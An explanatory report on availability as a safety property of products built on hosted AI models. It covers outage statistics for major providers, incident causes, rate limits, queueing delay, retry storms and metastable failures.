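# Availability as a safety property of AI systems that depend on remote models

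## What availability is, and when losing it becomes a safety problem

Availability is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service gives a correct answer soon enough to be useful. It matters to AI because many products contain no model of their own. They send each request over a network to a hosted model, an AI model that runs on another company's computers. The company that runs the model is the provider, and a product that cannot work without calls to it is a downstream product. A writing tool, a customer-service chat and a warehouse robot can all depend on the same hosted model, so an outage at the provider can disrupt all of them at once. Most users would only lose time, but a few could be injured, depending on what the product was doing when the answers stopped.

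### The path of one request

When a user types a question, the product sends it over the internet to the AI provider, together with the account's credentials. Some requests fail on the way. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running large services, puts the typical background error rate of internet providers at 0.01% to 1%. At the upper end, a product loses one request in a hundred before the AI provider receives it.

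The next steps vary between providers. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), who work at Microsoft, described the company's layout in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. The request first reaches an API gateway, which accepts outside traffic. If a header (metadata sent with the request) is missing or wrong, the request can fail even though the model is healthy.

The gateway passes the request to a load balancer, which uses health probes (small automatic tests of whether a machine is working) to choose the machines that will handle it. The load balancer also groups requests into batches and limits how many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, can wait in line. It can fail by overloading one group of machines while another has room, by refusing requests once the limit is reached, or by continuing to send requests to machines that cannot serve them. Ranganathan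 and colleagues inferred the last fault from the many serious incidents that appeared in their records as a generic server error.

The inference engine comes last. This software loads the model and computes the answer on a cluster of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Engines run out of memory or processing capacity, crash, or stall on long requests, and one faulty machine in the cluster can make a whole deployment unstable.

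The answer then has to get back to the customer. Under heavy load, some of Microsoft's speech models returned malformed output that the receiving software could not read. In other cases the engine finished and returned a success code, but the front end had already sent the customer a timeout error.

### Putting a number on it

The standard formula for availability uses two averages:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

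Mean time between failures (MTBF) here means the average time a service runs before it fails, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time it takes to get the service working again. QNX's *Terminology* (2024), from a maker of operating systems for embedded computers, gives the example of a system that runs for 1,000 hours and then takes one hour to recover. Its availability is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Kopetz (2011), in *Real-Time Systems*, a textbook on computers that control physical processes, calls the running time "mean time to failure" and uses MTBF for running time and repair time together, but the availability ratio is the same.

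A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the percentages convert easily.

| Availability | Downtime in a 30-day month | Failed requests per million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 10,000 |
| 99.5% | 3.6 hours | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 1,000 |

AWS's *Availability*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists 99.9% as a common availability goal for internal tools such as project trackers. The goal it lists for cash machines and telecommunications is 99.999%, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year.

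The same availability percentage can describe very different services. A service with 99.9% availability might go down for an hour every six weeks, or for one minute about every 17 hours. Somebody drafting a letter would hardly notice the one-minute gaps, but a machine that needs an answer every second would encounter about 43 of them a month.

The right-hand column of the table uses the other measure of availability, which divides successful requests by all valid requests. Google prefers it because a service with computers around the world is nearly always up somewhere, so "uptime" means little. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail up to 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target. However, this measure counts every failure equally, even though some matter more than others. Google gives the example that a failed sign-up by a new user matters more than a failed background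 check for new email. The difference is even greater for safety when one request is a plea for help and another is for a photo caption.

### Late answers

An answer that arrives after its deadline counts as a failure, even if it is correct. Kopetz sorts deadlines by what happens when a system misses them. A deadline is soft if the result still has some use afterwards and firm if it has none. A firm deadline is hard if missing it could have severe consequences. His example of a hard deadline is a road signal at a railway crossing, which protects people only if it turns red before the train arrives.

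Reliability engineers build the same idea into their measurements. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs* (SLOs are service level objectives, the targets a team sets for its service), a call counts as good only if it completes successfully in under 100 milliseconds. The right limit depends on the product. The average delay is a poor guide to whether a product will meet its limit, because queues can make the slowest few requests far slower than the typical one.

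The timeouts at Microsoft show how much it matters where availability is measured. For one customer, timeout errors made up 2.72% of requests in February 2025, nearly three times the total failures that a 99% target allows. A dashboard that counted only the engine's codes would have recorded these requests as successes whenever the engine eventually returned a success code. Engineers then introduced measures such as streaming, which keeps the connection alive by sending the answer piece by piece as the model produces it, and in March the figure was 0.47%. Ranganathan and colleagues call this an association and do not claim to have proved that the measures caused the drop.

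### Availability, reliability and safety

In ordinary speech, a "dependable" service works, keeps working and does no harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as readiness for correct service, reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment. Consequences are catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service. By these definitions, a service with a one-minute gap every 17 hours has decent availability and poor reliability, and it may or may not be safe.

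The taxonomy also covers how a provider's failure can spread to a product. When one system stops giving correct service, its failure becomes an external fault in any system that relies on it, and that system may fail too unless something in it absorbs the fault. AWS calls a dependency "hard" if its interruption also interrupts the application and "soft" if the application compensates. A product can't be more available than its hard dependencies, as Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) worked out for Google's services in *The Calculus of Service Availability*. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and add that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling where no alternative exists. On their account, the less a product does to tolerate its provider's failures, the more it trusts the provider in this sense, regardless of what its designers believe.

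They also list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) argues for keeping safety separate from reliability. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Since requirements can be wrong or incomplete, a system can meet every one of them and still cause a loss. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed this way, although no component failed. Its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during descent, which was expected. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines.

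Her argument also applies in reverse, since a system that fails often can be safe if it always fails into a harmless condition. The two properties conflict when a designer has to choose between retreating to that condition and continuing at greater risk. A hosted model that answers every request promptly has perfect uptime, but it is unsafe if its answers contain dangerous medical advice. A robot that stands still with its brakes on because its provider is down is safe, although it is useless until service returns.

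Shutting a system down is not always the cautious choice, though. Slides from a later talk by Leveson describe the battery fires on the Boeing 787, where the software had also met all its requirements. One module was supposed to vent battery smoke from the aircraft. Another shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, when battery voltage fell, so the smoke could not escape.

### When an outage is a safety matter

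Losing a service becomes a safety problem if the service prevents harm, if the system has no safe state to stop in, or if people have given up their other ways of doing the task.

In most systems, Leveson writes, safety is a constraint on how the system pursues its purpose. A chemical plant, for example, exists to make chemicals, but it must not poison the neighbours. In air traffic control and healthcare, safety is part of the purpose, so people lose some protection when the service is unavailable. A monthly average is a poor measure of availability for such systems. Kopetz gives the example of the monitoring and shutdown system in a nuclear power plant, which exists to work during a rare alarm that may never come. If the emergency that creates the need also overloads the service, it can fail when it is needed despite being available 99.9% of the year.

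*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". A railway can reach a safe state by turning every signal red, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its control computers must keep providing at least a minimal service after a fault. Engineers call such systems fail-operational, and *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) describes availability as crucial for them, whereas a fail-safe system puts safety ahead of continued operation. Stolte and colleagues add that nobody can judge a safe state from one component alone. If a steering motor stops producing torque after a fault, the car is safe only if a second motor can still steer it, and a car that pulls over relies on other drivers to adapt.

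Driving also shows what happens when people give up their other means of doing a task. In partly automated driving, the driver supervises throughout and can take over, so the system may simply stop operating when it fails. At higher levels of automation, the driver no longer watches all the time. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Fritzsch and Hellhake, 2021) explains that the system then has to keep operating through the failure and begin the move to a safe state itself. Because this requirement depends on what the human is doing, a similar one could arise for a hosted model without any change to its code, for instance if a hospital stopped training staff in a procedure that the model now handles. This condition is weaker than the other two, because losing the alternative endangers someone only when the undone task would have mattered to their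 safety. Otherwise it just makes the outage more expensive.

If a writing assistant loses its model, the user is left with an unfinished draft. This is not a safety problem, because the text prevents no harm, an unsent draft is a safe state, and most people can still write a paragraph themselves. The user may still miss a deadline and lose money. The outage would become a safety problem if the task were different, for example if a patient needed discharge instructions that night and nobody on the ward could write them without the tool anymore.

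A crisis chat service, where people in acute distress write to a hosted model, is different because its purpose is to prevent harm. The person writing is part of the system that matters, and silence in the middle of a conversation may not be a safe state for them, even though the stopped program does nothing dangerous. The harm would depend largely on what other help they can reach. If the screen shows the number of a staffed telephone line, they can call it. If the operator closed that line when the chat opened, the outage removes the last source of help. A slow reply could do some of the same damage, since the person may leave before it comes.

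For a moving robot, whether losing the remote model is a safety problem depends mostly on whether the robot has a safe state. A wheeled robot on a level warehouse floor can usually brake and wait, but it cannot safely do so halfway across a road, and neither can a robot that is lowering a patient into a bed. Where a safe state does exist, the robot does not need the remote model to reach it. Kopetz describes a watchdog, a separate device that monitors a regular signal from the controlling computer and forces the machine into its safe state if the signal fails to arrive. He notes that the machine then needs punctual answers for availability but no longer for safety. A robot with a watchdog on board could therefore lose its provider several times a day and inconvenience its owner without endangering anyone, provided it never goes anywhere that stopping is dangerous.

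Some products also call a hosted model to check a request or action before allowing it, such as sending a message that may be abusive or making a movement that may hit someone. If an outage prevents the check, a product fails open if it allows the request or action and fails closed if it blocks it. Which is safer depends on whether an unchecked action or a blocked one would do more harm.

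## How often hosted models fail, and from what causes

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported availability between 98.8% and 99.97% for their main services. Over 90 days, 98.8% means more than 25 hours of lost service, and 99.97% means about 40 minutes. Both companies publish these numbers on status pages, which are public web pages where a provider posts its uptime and incidents.

| Service | Earlier figure | Later figure |
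|---|---|---|
| claude.ai (chat site) | 98.82% (10 June) | 99.36% (26 August) |
| Claude API | 99.17% (10 June) | 99.46% (26 August) |
| ChatGPT | 99.64% (4 September) | 99.26% (26 November) |
| OpenAI APIs | 99.94% (4 September) | 99.97% (26 November) |

The June figures come from Anthropic (2026) and the August figures from a later version of the same page. The September figures come from Notebookcheck's news article *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, and OpenAI published the November figures. Each set of figures covers the preceding 90 days. The API rows matter most for downstream products, which usually call a provider's API (the interface it offers to other companies' software) rather than its chat site.

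### What an uptime figure hides

Converting these percentages into hours is less safe than it looks, because providers have not counted every minute of trouble in full. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, give the formula that companies such as OpenAI used:

counted outage minutes = major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes

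An outage is major if it affects most users and partial if it affects a fairly small fraction of them. In the 14 months to August 2024, Anthropic's API had 1,675 minutes of outage, all of it partial. The formula multiplies partial outages by 0.3, which reduces the total to 502 minutes. Notebookcheck converted claude.ai's 99.4% uptime in early September 2026 into 13 hours of downtime. If Anthropic still used the 0.3 weighting, there could have been up to 43 hours in which some users had no service.

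Grouping components can also understate availability. OpenAI's 99.26% for ChatGPT covers 16 components and is lower than the figure for any one of them. The worst component, Agent, had 99.55%, and ordinary conversations had 99.95%. These numbers are consistent with a rule that counts the whole group as down whenever any part of it is. Someone who only chatted would have lost about one hour in 90 days, while the headline figure implies 16 hours. OpenAI notes that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's availability may differ.

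A product may also depend on services whose failures barely affect the API's availability figure. In the first half of November 2026, Anthropic logged a fault at Microsoft that caused many requests to Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector to return errors for about a day. During a separate incident on 13 November, some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and others never ran. Either fault could have completely stopped an assistant that reads a clinic's calendar each morning from working.

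Outages are also spread unevenly across days, which averages over months don't show. Chu and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's API had no recorded outage on 92.68% of days up to August 2024. On its worst day, it was available only 80.57% of the time, even with partial outages discounted.

Outside monitors get very different results. APIStatus.watch's *Is OpenAI Down* (2026) gave OpenAI 90.53% uptime over 19 days in September, with outages or degraded performance on 13 of those days. Including degraded performance probably explains much of the gap from OpenAI's own figures. The availability a product experiences might be closer to the monitor's figure if it needs fast and complete answers, or to OpenAI's if it can wait and retry.

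User reports are another check. Ookla owns Downdetector, a website where people report that a service is not working, and analysed its American reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports. Four major AI apps had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. The threshold is relative to each service's normal volume, so it partly corrects for differences in popularity. The count still depends on how many people notice and complain, so a failure that hit only an API at night could produce almost no reports.

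### How long outages last, and when they come

Chu and colleagues collected every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI (which offers chatbots with personas) had published up to 31 August 2024. Their data covers eight services and more than 500 incident reports. The median time to resolve an incident was around one hour for most services. More than 90% of incidents ended within ten hours, but 6% of OpenAI's and 8% of Anthropic's lasted over a day.

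The median time from the start of one incident to the start of the next was about two days for both companies' APIs. The averages were over five days because incidents tended to cluster, with quieter stretches in between. A product built on either API therefore had to expect incidents regularly, although many were minor.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents were much more common on weekdays than at weekends, and all three companies had most of their incidents between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Either heavier use or engineers releasing changes during the working day would explain this, and the status records cannot separate the two. Either way, a tool used in American office hours would have had worse availability than the round-the-clock average.

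Failures also spread between a company's services. According to the incident reports, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services in the study, while only 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of its services. A developer who planned to fall back from Anthropic's API to its chat site would usually have found the chat site affected too.

Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different providers, but they had little data on this point. ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude had one, or 24%, compared with 11% of days overall. Both failed more often on weekdays, which would produce some of that overlap without any shared cause. OpenAI's API had an outage on only one of the 25 days when Anthropic's did. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*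 reported that the providers had identified no common cause.

The largest and most current record is the AI Incident and Disruption Archive (*AIDA*; Wu, 2026), which combines status pages, postmortems (written accounts of incidents and their causes), archived web pages and news reports from January 2025 to October 2026. Removing duplicates reduced 8,189 raw reports to 5,868 incidents at 30 providers, including cloud and software companies as well as model vendors. For example, Moonshot, a Chinese provider, had opened 35 hourly tickets for a single outage in July 2026.

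Seventeen of the providers train and serve their own models. Among their incidents, Wu picked out 709 disruptions that mattered to developers and lasted from 60 minutes to 24 hours, totaling 2,586.5 hours. Anthropic had 303 of them, averaging 2.8 hours each, and OpenAI had 175, averaging 5.1 hours. In the older data, Chu and colleagues had also found that Anthropic's incidents were more frequent and shorter than OpenAI's.

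OpenAI's disruptions add up to 887 hours, around 5.5% of the 22 months. If each had been a full outage, OpenAI's availability would have been below 95%, far lower than the company reports. Many presumably affected only some models, features or requests. The count is also a flawed way to rank providers, because a company that posts every fault will look worse than one that posts only a few of them, and because it excludes interruptions shorter than an hour.

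AI services seem to have more serious incidents than other online services that developers use. APIStatus.watch's *API Reliability Report October 2026* (2026) counted 199 incidents that 84 services themselves rated major or critical. Seven AI services accounted for 38 of these, or about five each, compared with about two each for the rest. The report covers a single month, and companies differ in what they call major.

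### What goes wrong inside

Public records rarely explain why a service failed. Only about 6% of the reports that Chu and colleagues studied came with a postmortem, and Wu found that 95% of vendors' status reports gave no cause. The best evidence on causes comes from inside Microsoft, where Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. Engineers read each incident's record and assigned it one cause. Two people separately labelled a sample of 31 incidents and agreed on about 90% of them.

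| Cause | Incidents | Most common faults within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 (60%) | Timeouts (40%), exhausted resources (29%), crashes (12%) |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Wrong deployment templates (26%), faulty machines (19%) |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Wrong or missing headers (81%), invalid output (19%) |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Faults while releasing changes (33%) |

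The inference engine is prone to failure because its workload is hard to predict. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the engine keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a memory store called the KV cache. Longer conversations take up more of this store, and the engine serves many conversations at once, so a burst of long requests can fill the memory or slow everyone's answers until the client software times out. In one of Microsoft's cases, bursts of traffic overwhelmed the parts of the system that process images, and customers received refusals and timeouts. Engineers responded by limiting how much work could queue and how much each client could send.

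The customer sees little of this. The product usually receives a three-digit HTTP status code, the standard way for a web server to report the outcome of a request. Codes beginning with 4 nominally indicate a problem with the request, and those beginning with 5 indicate a problem with the server.

| Code | Meaning | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Server error of no stated kind | 74% |
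| 408 | The request took too long | 10% |
| 503 | The service is temporarily unavailable | 9% |
| 429 | The client sent too many requests | 3% |
| 424 | Something the request depended on failed | 3% |
| 504 | An intermediate server got no answer in time | 1% |

The error codes do not reliably identify the cause. About 38 of the incidents were engine timeouts, but only 17 appeared under the two timeout codes, so more than half of the timeouts must have reached customers under another code, most likely a plain 500. A 500 does not distinguish an overloaded engine, where an immediate retry adds to the load, from a single faulty machine, where a retry on another machine would succeed.

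The table shows shares of incidents, and the shares of failed requests could be very different. Code 429 probably accounts for more than 3% of failed requests in daily use, because a provider sends it when a customer exceeds a set rate, and a refusal that works as intended would not usually count as an incident.

Ranganathan and colleagues found that 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the network address at which a service offers a particular model or deployment. They take this as a sign that Microsoft contained its faults well. But the figure applies to ordinary serious incidents and is weak evidence about rare large ones, because all 156 incidents had a grade of 2 or 2.5 on Microsoft's scale from 0, the most critical, to 4. The failures most likely to hit many endpoints at once would have a grade of 0 or 1, and the dataset contains none of those.

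The incidents also took much longer to resolve than those on public status pages. A quarter of them took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025, and more than 49 in May. In Chu and colleagues' data, only about a quarter of the OpenAI incidents lasted more than three hours. A fault at a single endpoint may stay open for days without appearing on a public page. In nearly half of the incidents, the engineers only monitored the fault, because it was temporary or the system repaired itself. Another 28% needed an urgent change to code or settings, which was the slowest remedy.

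Most of these incidents involved models that do not reason at length before answering, and the typical request finished in under 0.3 seconds. Agents that work for minutes or hours put a different load on an engine, so the proportions may have changed since then.

The causes look different from outside. Among those of Wu's 709 disruptions for which the provider stated a cause, 27% involved a cloud company that the provider relied on. Changes to software or settings accounted for 20%, too little capacity for 19%, software bugs for 15% and network routing for 14%. Providers explained only a small minority of the incidents, and they may be more willing to name a cause when another company is at fault.

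### Failures that the provider does not notice

An older Microsoft study shows that customers sometimes learn of a failure first. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents with an equal number from the company's other cloud services. People, including customers and engineers, detected 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Automatic monitors detected the rest. The monitors for the AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% against 3.8%.

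AI incidents took about 70% longer to mitigate than other incidents, with averages of 1.12 and 0.65 time units. Microsoft does not disclose the real unit, so the absolute times are unknown. Chen and colleagues link the delay to detection, because reports written by people more often went to the wrong team first.

The data covers June 2020 to February 2024 and may not reflect current services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview then, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. In the 2025 sample from Ranganathan and colleagues, monitors detected 74% of incidents before any customer reported them. Better tools may explain this, but that sample contained only serious incidents, which are probably easier to notice.

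One reason for the weak detection, and one likely to persist, is that a monitor that checks only whether a server responds will miss invalid inference, where the model runs but its output is wrong or unusable. Of the severe AI incidents, 14.5% involved invalid inference. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a study of 150 incidents in products that combine models with other software, found that such silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Uptime figures and outage registries mostly cover failures that somebody noticed, so they probably understate silent failures the most.

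### Needing a model to build a product, and needing it to run one

The outage hours in a registry do not show who was affected or how. If a product calls a hosted model while it is working, it has a run-time dependence on the model, and an outage stops the product or forces it to use a substitute. If engineers use the model only to write or test software that then runs without it, the product has a development-time dependence, and an outage only delays changes to it.

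Wu tested the difference in a market where both activities leave a public record. On the Ethereum blockchain, automated traders profit from price gaps between exchanges and from the order of transactions. Their programs are stored on the blockchain, so anyone can see when a trader releases a new program and when an existing one trades. Wu compared these records with outages at OpenAI and Anthropic, using about 9,000 accounts that traded this way or released the programs.

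On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 0.67 of its usual level (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92). It was 0.66 two days later. On the third day it rose to 1.23, which could reflect developers finishing delayed work, although the interval for that figure is also consistent with no change. Wu also counted all the lasting programs that the same accounts released, more than nine tenths of which were unrelated to trading. That count was 0.94 of its usual level on the first day, with an interval consistent with no change, so a general slowdown in releases is unlikely to explain the drop in trading programs.

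Existing bots kept trading during the outages. In outage hours across all 17 model vendors, trades that exploit price gaps ran at 0.99 of the normal rate (interval 0.96 to 1.02). On Base, a faster network built on top of Ethereum, the figure was 1.00. These results alone could mean that the traders never used AI, but the drop in new releases suggests that they used it to write their programs. Speed is another reason to expect this pattern, because a winning bot decides within milliseconds and a call to a hosted language model takes seconds.

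One result fits less neatly. Bots that close out loans whose collateral has lost too much value closed far fewer during outages, between about a fifth and a half of the comparison level. Wu does not settle what caused the drop. These closures come in bursts when prices move, and in some comparisons the number was already low before the outage began. The blockchain also does not record which traders use which AI tools, so the evidence for development-time dependence remains indirect.

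A warehouse robot can depend on a hosted model during development or during operation. If its engineers wrote the control software with an AI assistant but the software runs on board, the robot keeps working during an outage at the provider. If it sends camera images to a hosted model to decide where to move, it loses that guidance in the same outage. Development-time dependence could become a safety problem if the engineers urgently needed to fix a dangerous fault and could no longer do so without the assistant. Wu's data include delayed trading software but no case of this kind.

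## Overload: rate limits, queues, retries and load shedding

A hosted model with no faults can still fail to answer if more work arrives than its computers can do. Overload caused many of the engine failures at Microsoft that Ranganathan and colleagues studied. Customers' reactions can make an overload worse, and even keep it going after its original cause has gone.

### Rate limits

Providers protect themselves partly by throttling, which means refusing or slowing requests above a set rate. They usually limit both requests and tokens per minute, and a customer who exceeds either limit gets an error. *Rate limits*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists the limits in force in December 2026. On the lowest standard tier, a customer can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute, and can receive up to 100,000 output tokens. A customer who used all 4,000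 requests would have an average of 25 output tokens per answer, or about one sentence, so most products will reach a token limit long before the request limit.

Anthropic enforces these limits with a token bucket, an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. Each request takes out what it uses, and Anthropic refuses any request that needs more than is left. Suppose a product may use 30,000 input tokens a minute, so its bucket holds at most 30,000 and refills at 500 a second. Suppose the product then sends an 8,000-token document every second.

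| Time | Document | Tokens in the bucket | Result | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First | 30,000 | Accepted | 22,000 |
| 1 s | Second | 22,500 | Accepted | 14,500 |
| 2 s | Third | 15,000 | Accepted | 7,000 |
| 3 s | Fourth | 7,500 | Refused with HTTP 429 | 7,500 |
| 4 s | Fourth again | 8,000 | Accepted | 0 |

The 429 response often carries a "retry-after" header that gives the number of seconds to wait, in this case one second. After the fourth document, the product can send only one document every 16 seconds, although it has made just five requests. A real bucket may also hold less than a full minute's allowance. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, in which case even a short burst would exceed the limit.

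Providers differ in which tokens they count. Anthropic counts output as the model produces it. OpenAI counts it in advance, as the larger of an estimate based on the request's length and the maximum answer length the developer has set, so a high maximum uses up the allowance on tokens the model may never write. Anthropic does not count input that it reads from a cache of recent prompts. In its example, a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache. If a change to the prompt made the cached text unusable, that customer would be far over the limit and could have most of its requests refused until the cache filled again.

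Both companies also limit how fast usage can grow. OpenAI advises customers who reach a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Those who grow faster can get a 429 error while still within their ordinary limits. At the recommended pace, a tenfold increase takes nearly an hour and a half. This could be dangerous for a service people use in emergencies, such as a chat line for flood victims, because its traffic would jump when they most needed answers.

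A 429 can also mean that the customer has reached a spending cap. Anthropic's lowest standard tier is capped at $500 a month, and a customer who reaches the cap gets no more answers until the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. The customer's product could be down for weeks while the provider's status page shows no incident. This kind of 429 never has a retry-after header, and the software has to check a more detailed error code to determine that retrying is pointless.

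Limits apply to a whole organization, so one team's bulk job can use up the allowance that another team's patient-facing tool needs. Anthropic lets customers prevent this by setting separate limits for each workspace, a subdivision of their account. In its example, an organization with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. A customer within all its limits may still get no answer. Anthropic describes its limits as maximum usage, not guaranteed minimums, and OpenAI returns a 503 error whenever the model is overloaded.

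### Queues near full capacity

When a request arrives, the provider can measure the prompt but cannot tell how much work the request will take, because the length of the answer is unknown until the model stops writing. The answer could be a single word labeling an email as spam or a 20-page report. Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the company's reliability handbook, explains that requests per second often proved a poor measure of load even for ordinary services, so Google prefers to measure the processor time each request consumes. Long prompts add to the load by filling the KV cache. In the Microsoft incident where bursts of traffic overwhelmed image processing, the overload was made worse by requests with unusually high sampling parameters, which are settings for how the model generates its answer.

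Requests that arrive while the engine is busy have to wait. The simplest model of a queue gives the average time from a request's arrival to its answer:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of requests the server can finish per second, λ is the average number that arrive per second, and W is in seconds. In the table, μ is 10.

| Arrivals per second (λ) | Mean time (W) | Time that the slowest 1% exceed |
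|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 s | 0.9 s |
| 8 | 0.5 s | 2.3 s |
| 9 | 1 s | 4.6 s |
| 9.9 | 10 s | 46 s |

Traffic grows by less than a quarter between the second row and the last, but the mean time grows 20-fold. Requests arrive in random bunches, and the server can clear a bunch only with its spare capacity, μ − λ. It has almost no spare capacity at 9.9 arrivals a second, so each bunch is still waiting when the next one comes.

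The formula gives a long-run average for a single server that handles one request at a time. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate below μ, and that service times follow an exponential distribution, with most short and a few long. It also assumes that the queue has no maximum length and that clients never give up or retry. The right-hand column also assumes that the server takes requests in order of arrival.

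Several of these assumptions don't hold for language models. Engines process many requests together, and the work per request may vary more than an exponential distribution allows. The more general Pollaczek–Khinchine formula accounts for this variation. With eight arrivals a second, it gives an average wait before processing of 0.2 seconds if every request takes the same time, 0.4 seconds under the exponential assumption, and one second if the standard deviation of processing time is twice the mean. The simple formula is therefore useful for showing how steeply delay rises near capacity, but not for predicting the delay of a particular service.

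Microsoft's measurements are loosely consistent with this. Between April and June 2025, the number of tokens its models generated rose by 27%, and the time within which three quarters of requests received their first token rose from 0.21 to 0.27 seconds. Ranganathan and colleagues suggest that the engines may have been nearing saturation, but also name inefficient memory use as a possible cause.

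Rare slow calls matter more when a job depends on many calls, as Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso of Google showed in *The Tail at Scale* (2013). A job that makes 100 calls in parallel has to wait for the slowest one. If each call has a 1% chance of being slow, the chance that none is slow is 0.99^100, or 37%, so 63% of jobs are slow. At the same rate, an AI agent that makes 20 calls, in parallel or one after another, would meet at least one slow call in 18% of its jobs. Both figures assume that slow calls occur independently. During an overload, many calls are slow at the same time, so nearly every job started then is slow.

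One remedy from the same article is to send a second copy of any unusually slow request and use whichever answer comes first. If the client waits until 95% of requests would normally have finished, it duplicates only about 5% of them. But when the service is overloaded, nearly every request takes that long, so the same rule could almost double its traffic.

### How retries multiply the load

Retrying is sensible after a brief fault, but it also makes a small outage more likely to become a retry storm, a surge of repeated requests that keeps the service overloaded. If 1% of calls fail independently, a single retry reduces the failure rate to one in 10,000. The AWS engineer Brooker (2021), in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, warns that this benefit is misleading, because a team that watches its daily error rate will see the improvement but not the added risk.

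Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose a product calls an internal service, which calls a gateway, which calls the hosted model, and each of the three makes up to three attempts. If the model keeps failing, the gateway calls it three times before returning an error. The internal service then calls the gateway twice more, for a total of nine calls to the model. The product also tries the internal service three times, so one user click can send 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to a model that is already failing. Developers can build such a stack by accident. OpenAI's official libraries retry some failed requests automatically, and the company advises developers who write their own retry code to turn off the built-in retries or count them.

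Even a single layer of retries can cause a growing overload. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100, an excess of only 1%. It rejects 100, and the client sends them again a second later along with the next 10,100. The server then receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then 300 a second later, and so on. If rejecting requests takes a lot of work, the server may stay overloaded even after new traffic falls to 9,000 a second.

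*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a retry storm among 100 AI agents running in parallel to test how well conversations survive a switch between providers. A mock provider imitated a real one's delays, rate limits and brief faults. When it returned a 502, an error that an intermediate server sends when it gets a bad response, all the agents failed at once. Each was set to retry after the same fixed interval, such as one second, so they all retried together, exceeded the rate limit, and waited the same interval before trying again. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, although the original fault was momentary.

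The 25% comes from a stress test and depends on its settings. The script that Pandey and Singh published to reproduce the effect uses a provider that accepts only 15 requests a minute. That provider needs more than six minutes to serve 100 agents, however they time their retries, so many would fail under any scheme that stopped retrying sooner. The test does show how identical retry settings can synchronize clients that have no other connection. A fleet of robots or medical devices running the same software could synchronize in the same way, because a fault at the provider would start all their retry timers together.

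### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave a common name to failures in which a temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger is gone.

Brooker describes a typical case in which a short fault or a burst of traffic creates a queue, which delays answers until clients stop waiting for them. The server keeps working through the abandoned requests while clients send new ones that join the back of the queue. It is fully busy and finishes every request, but always too late for anyone to use the answer. The service's availability is 0%, even though every machine is healthy and traffic has returned to a level the system handled easily an hour earlier. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), a queue with retries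 was still full ten minutes after the extra load ended.

A system is vulnerable to metastable failure when it runs well in normal conditions but could not recover from a temporary overload. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second, but if the cache then fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Operators run systems this way because it is much cheaper than keeping enough capacity for the worst case.

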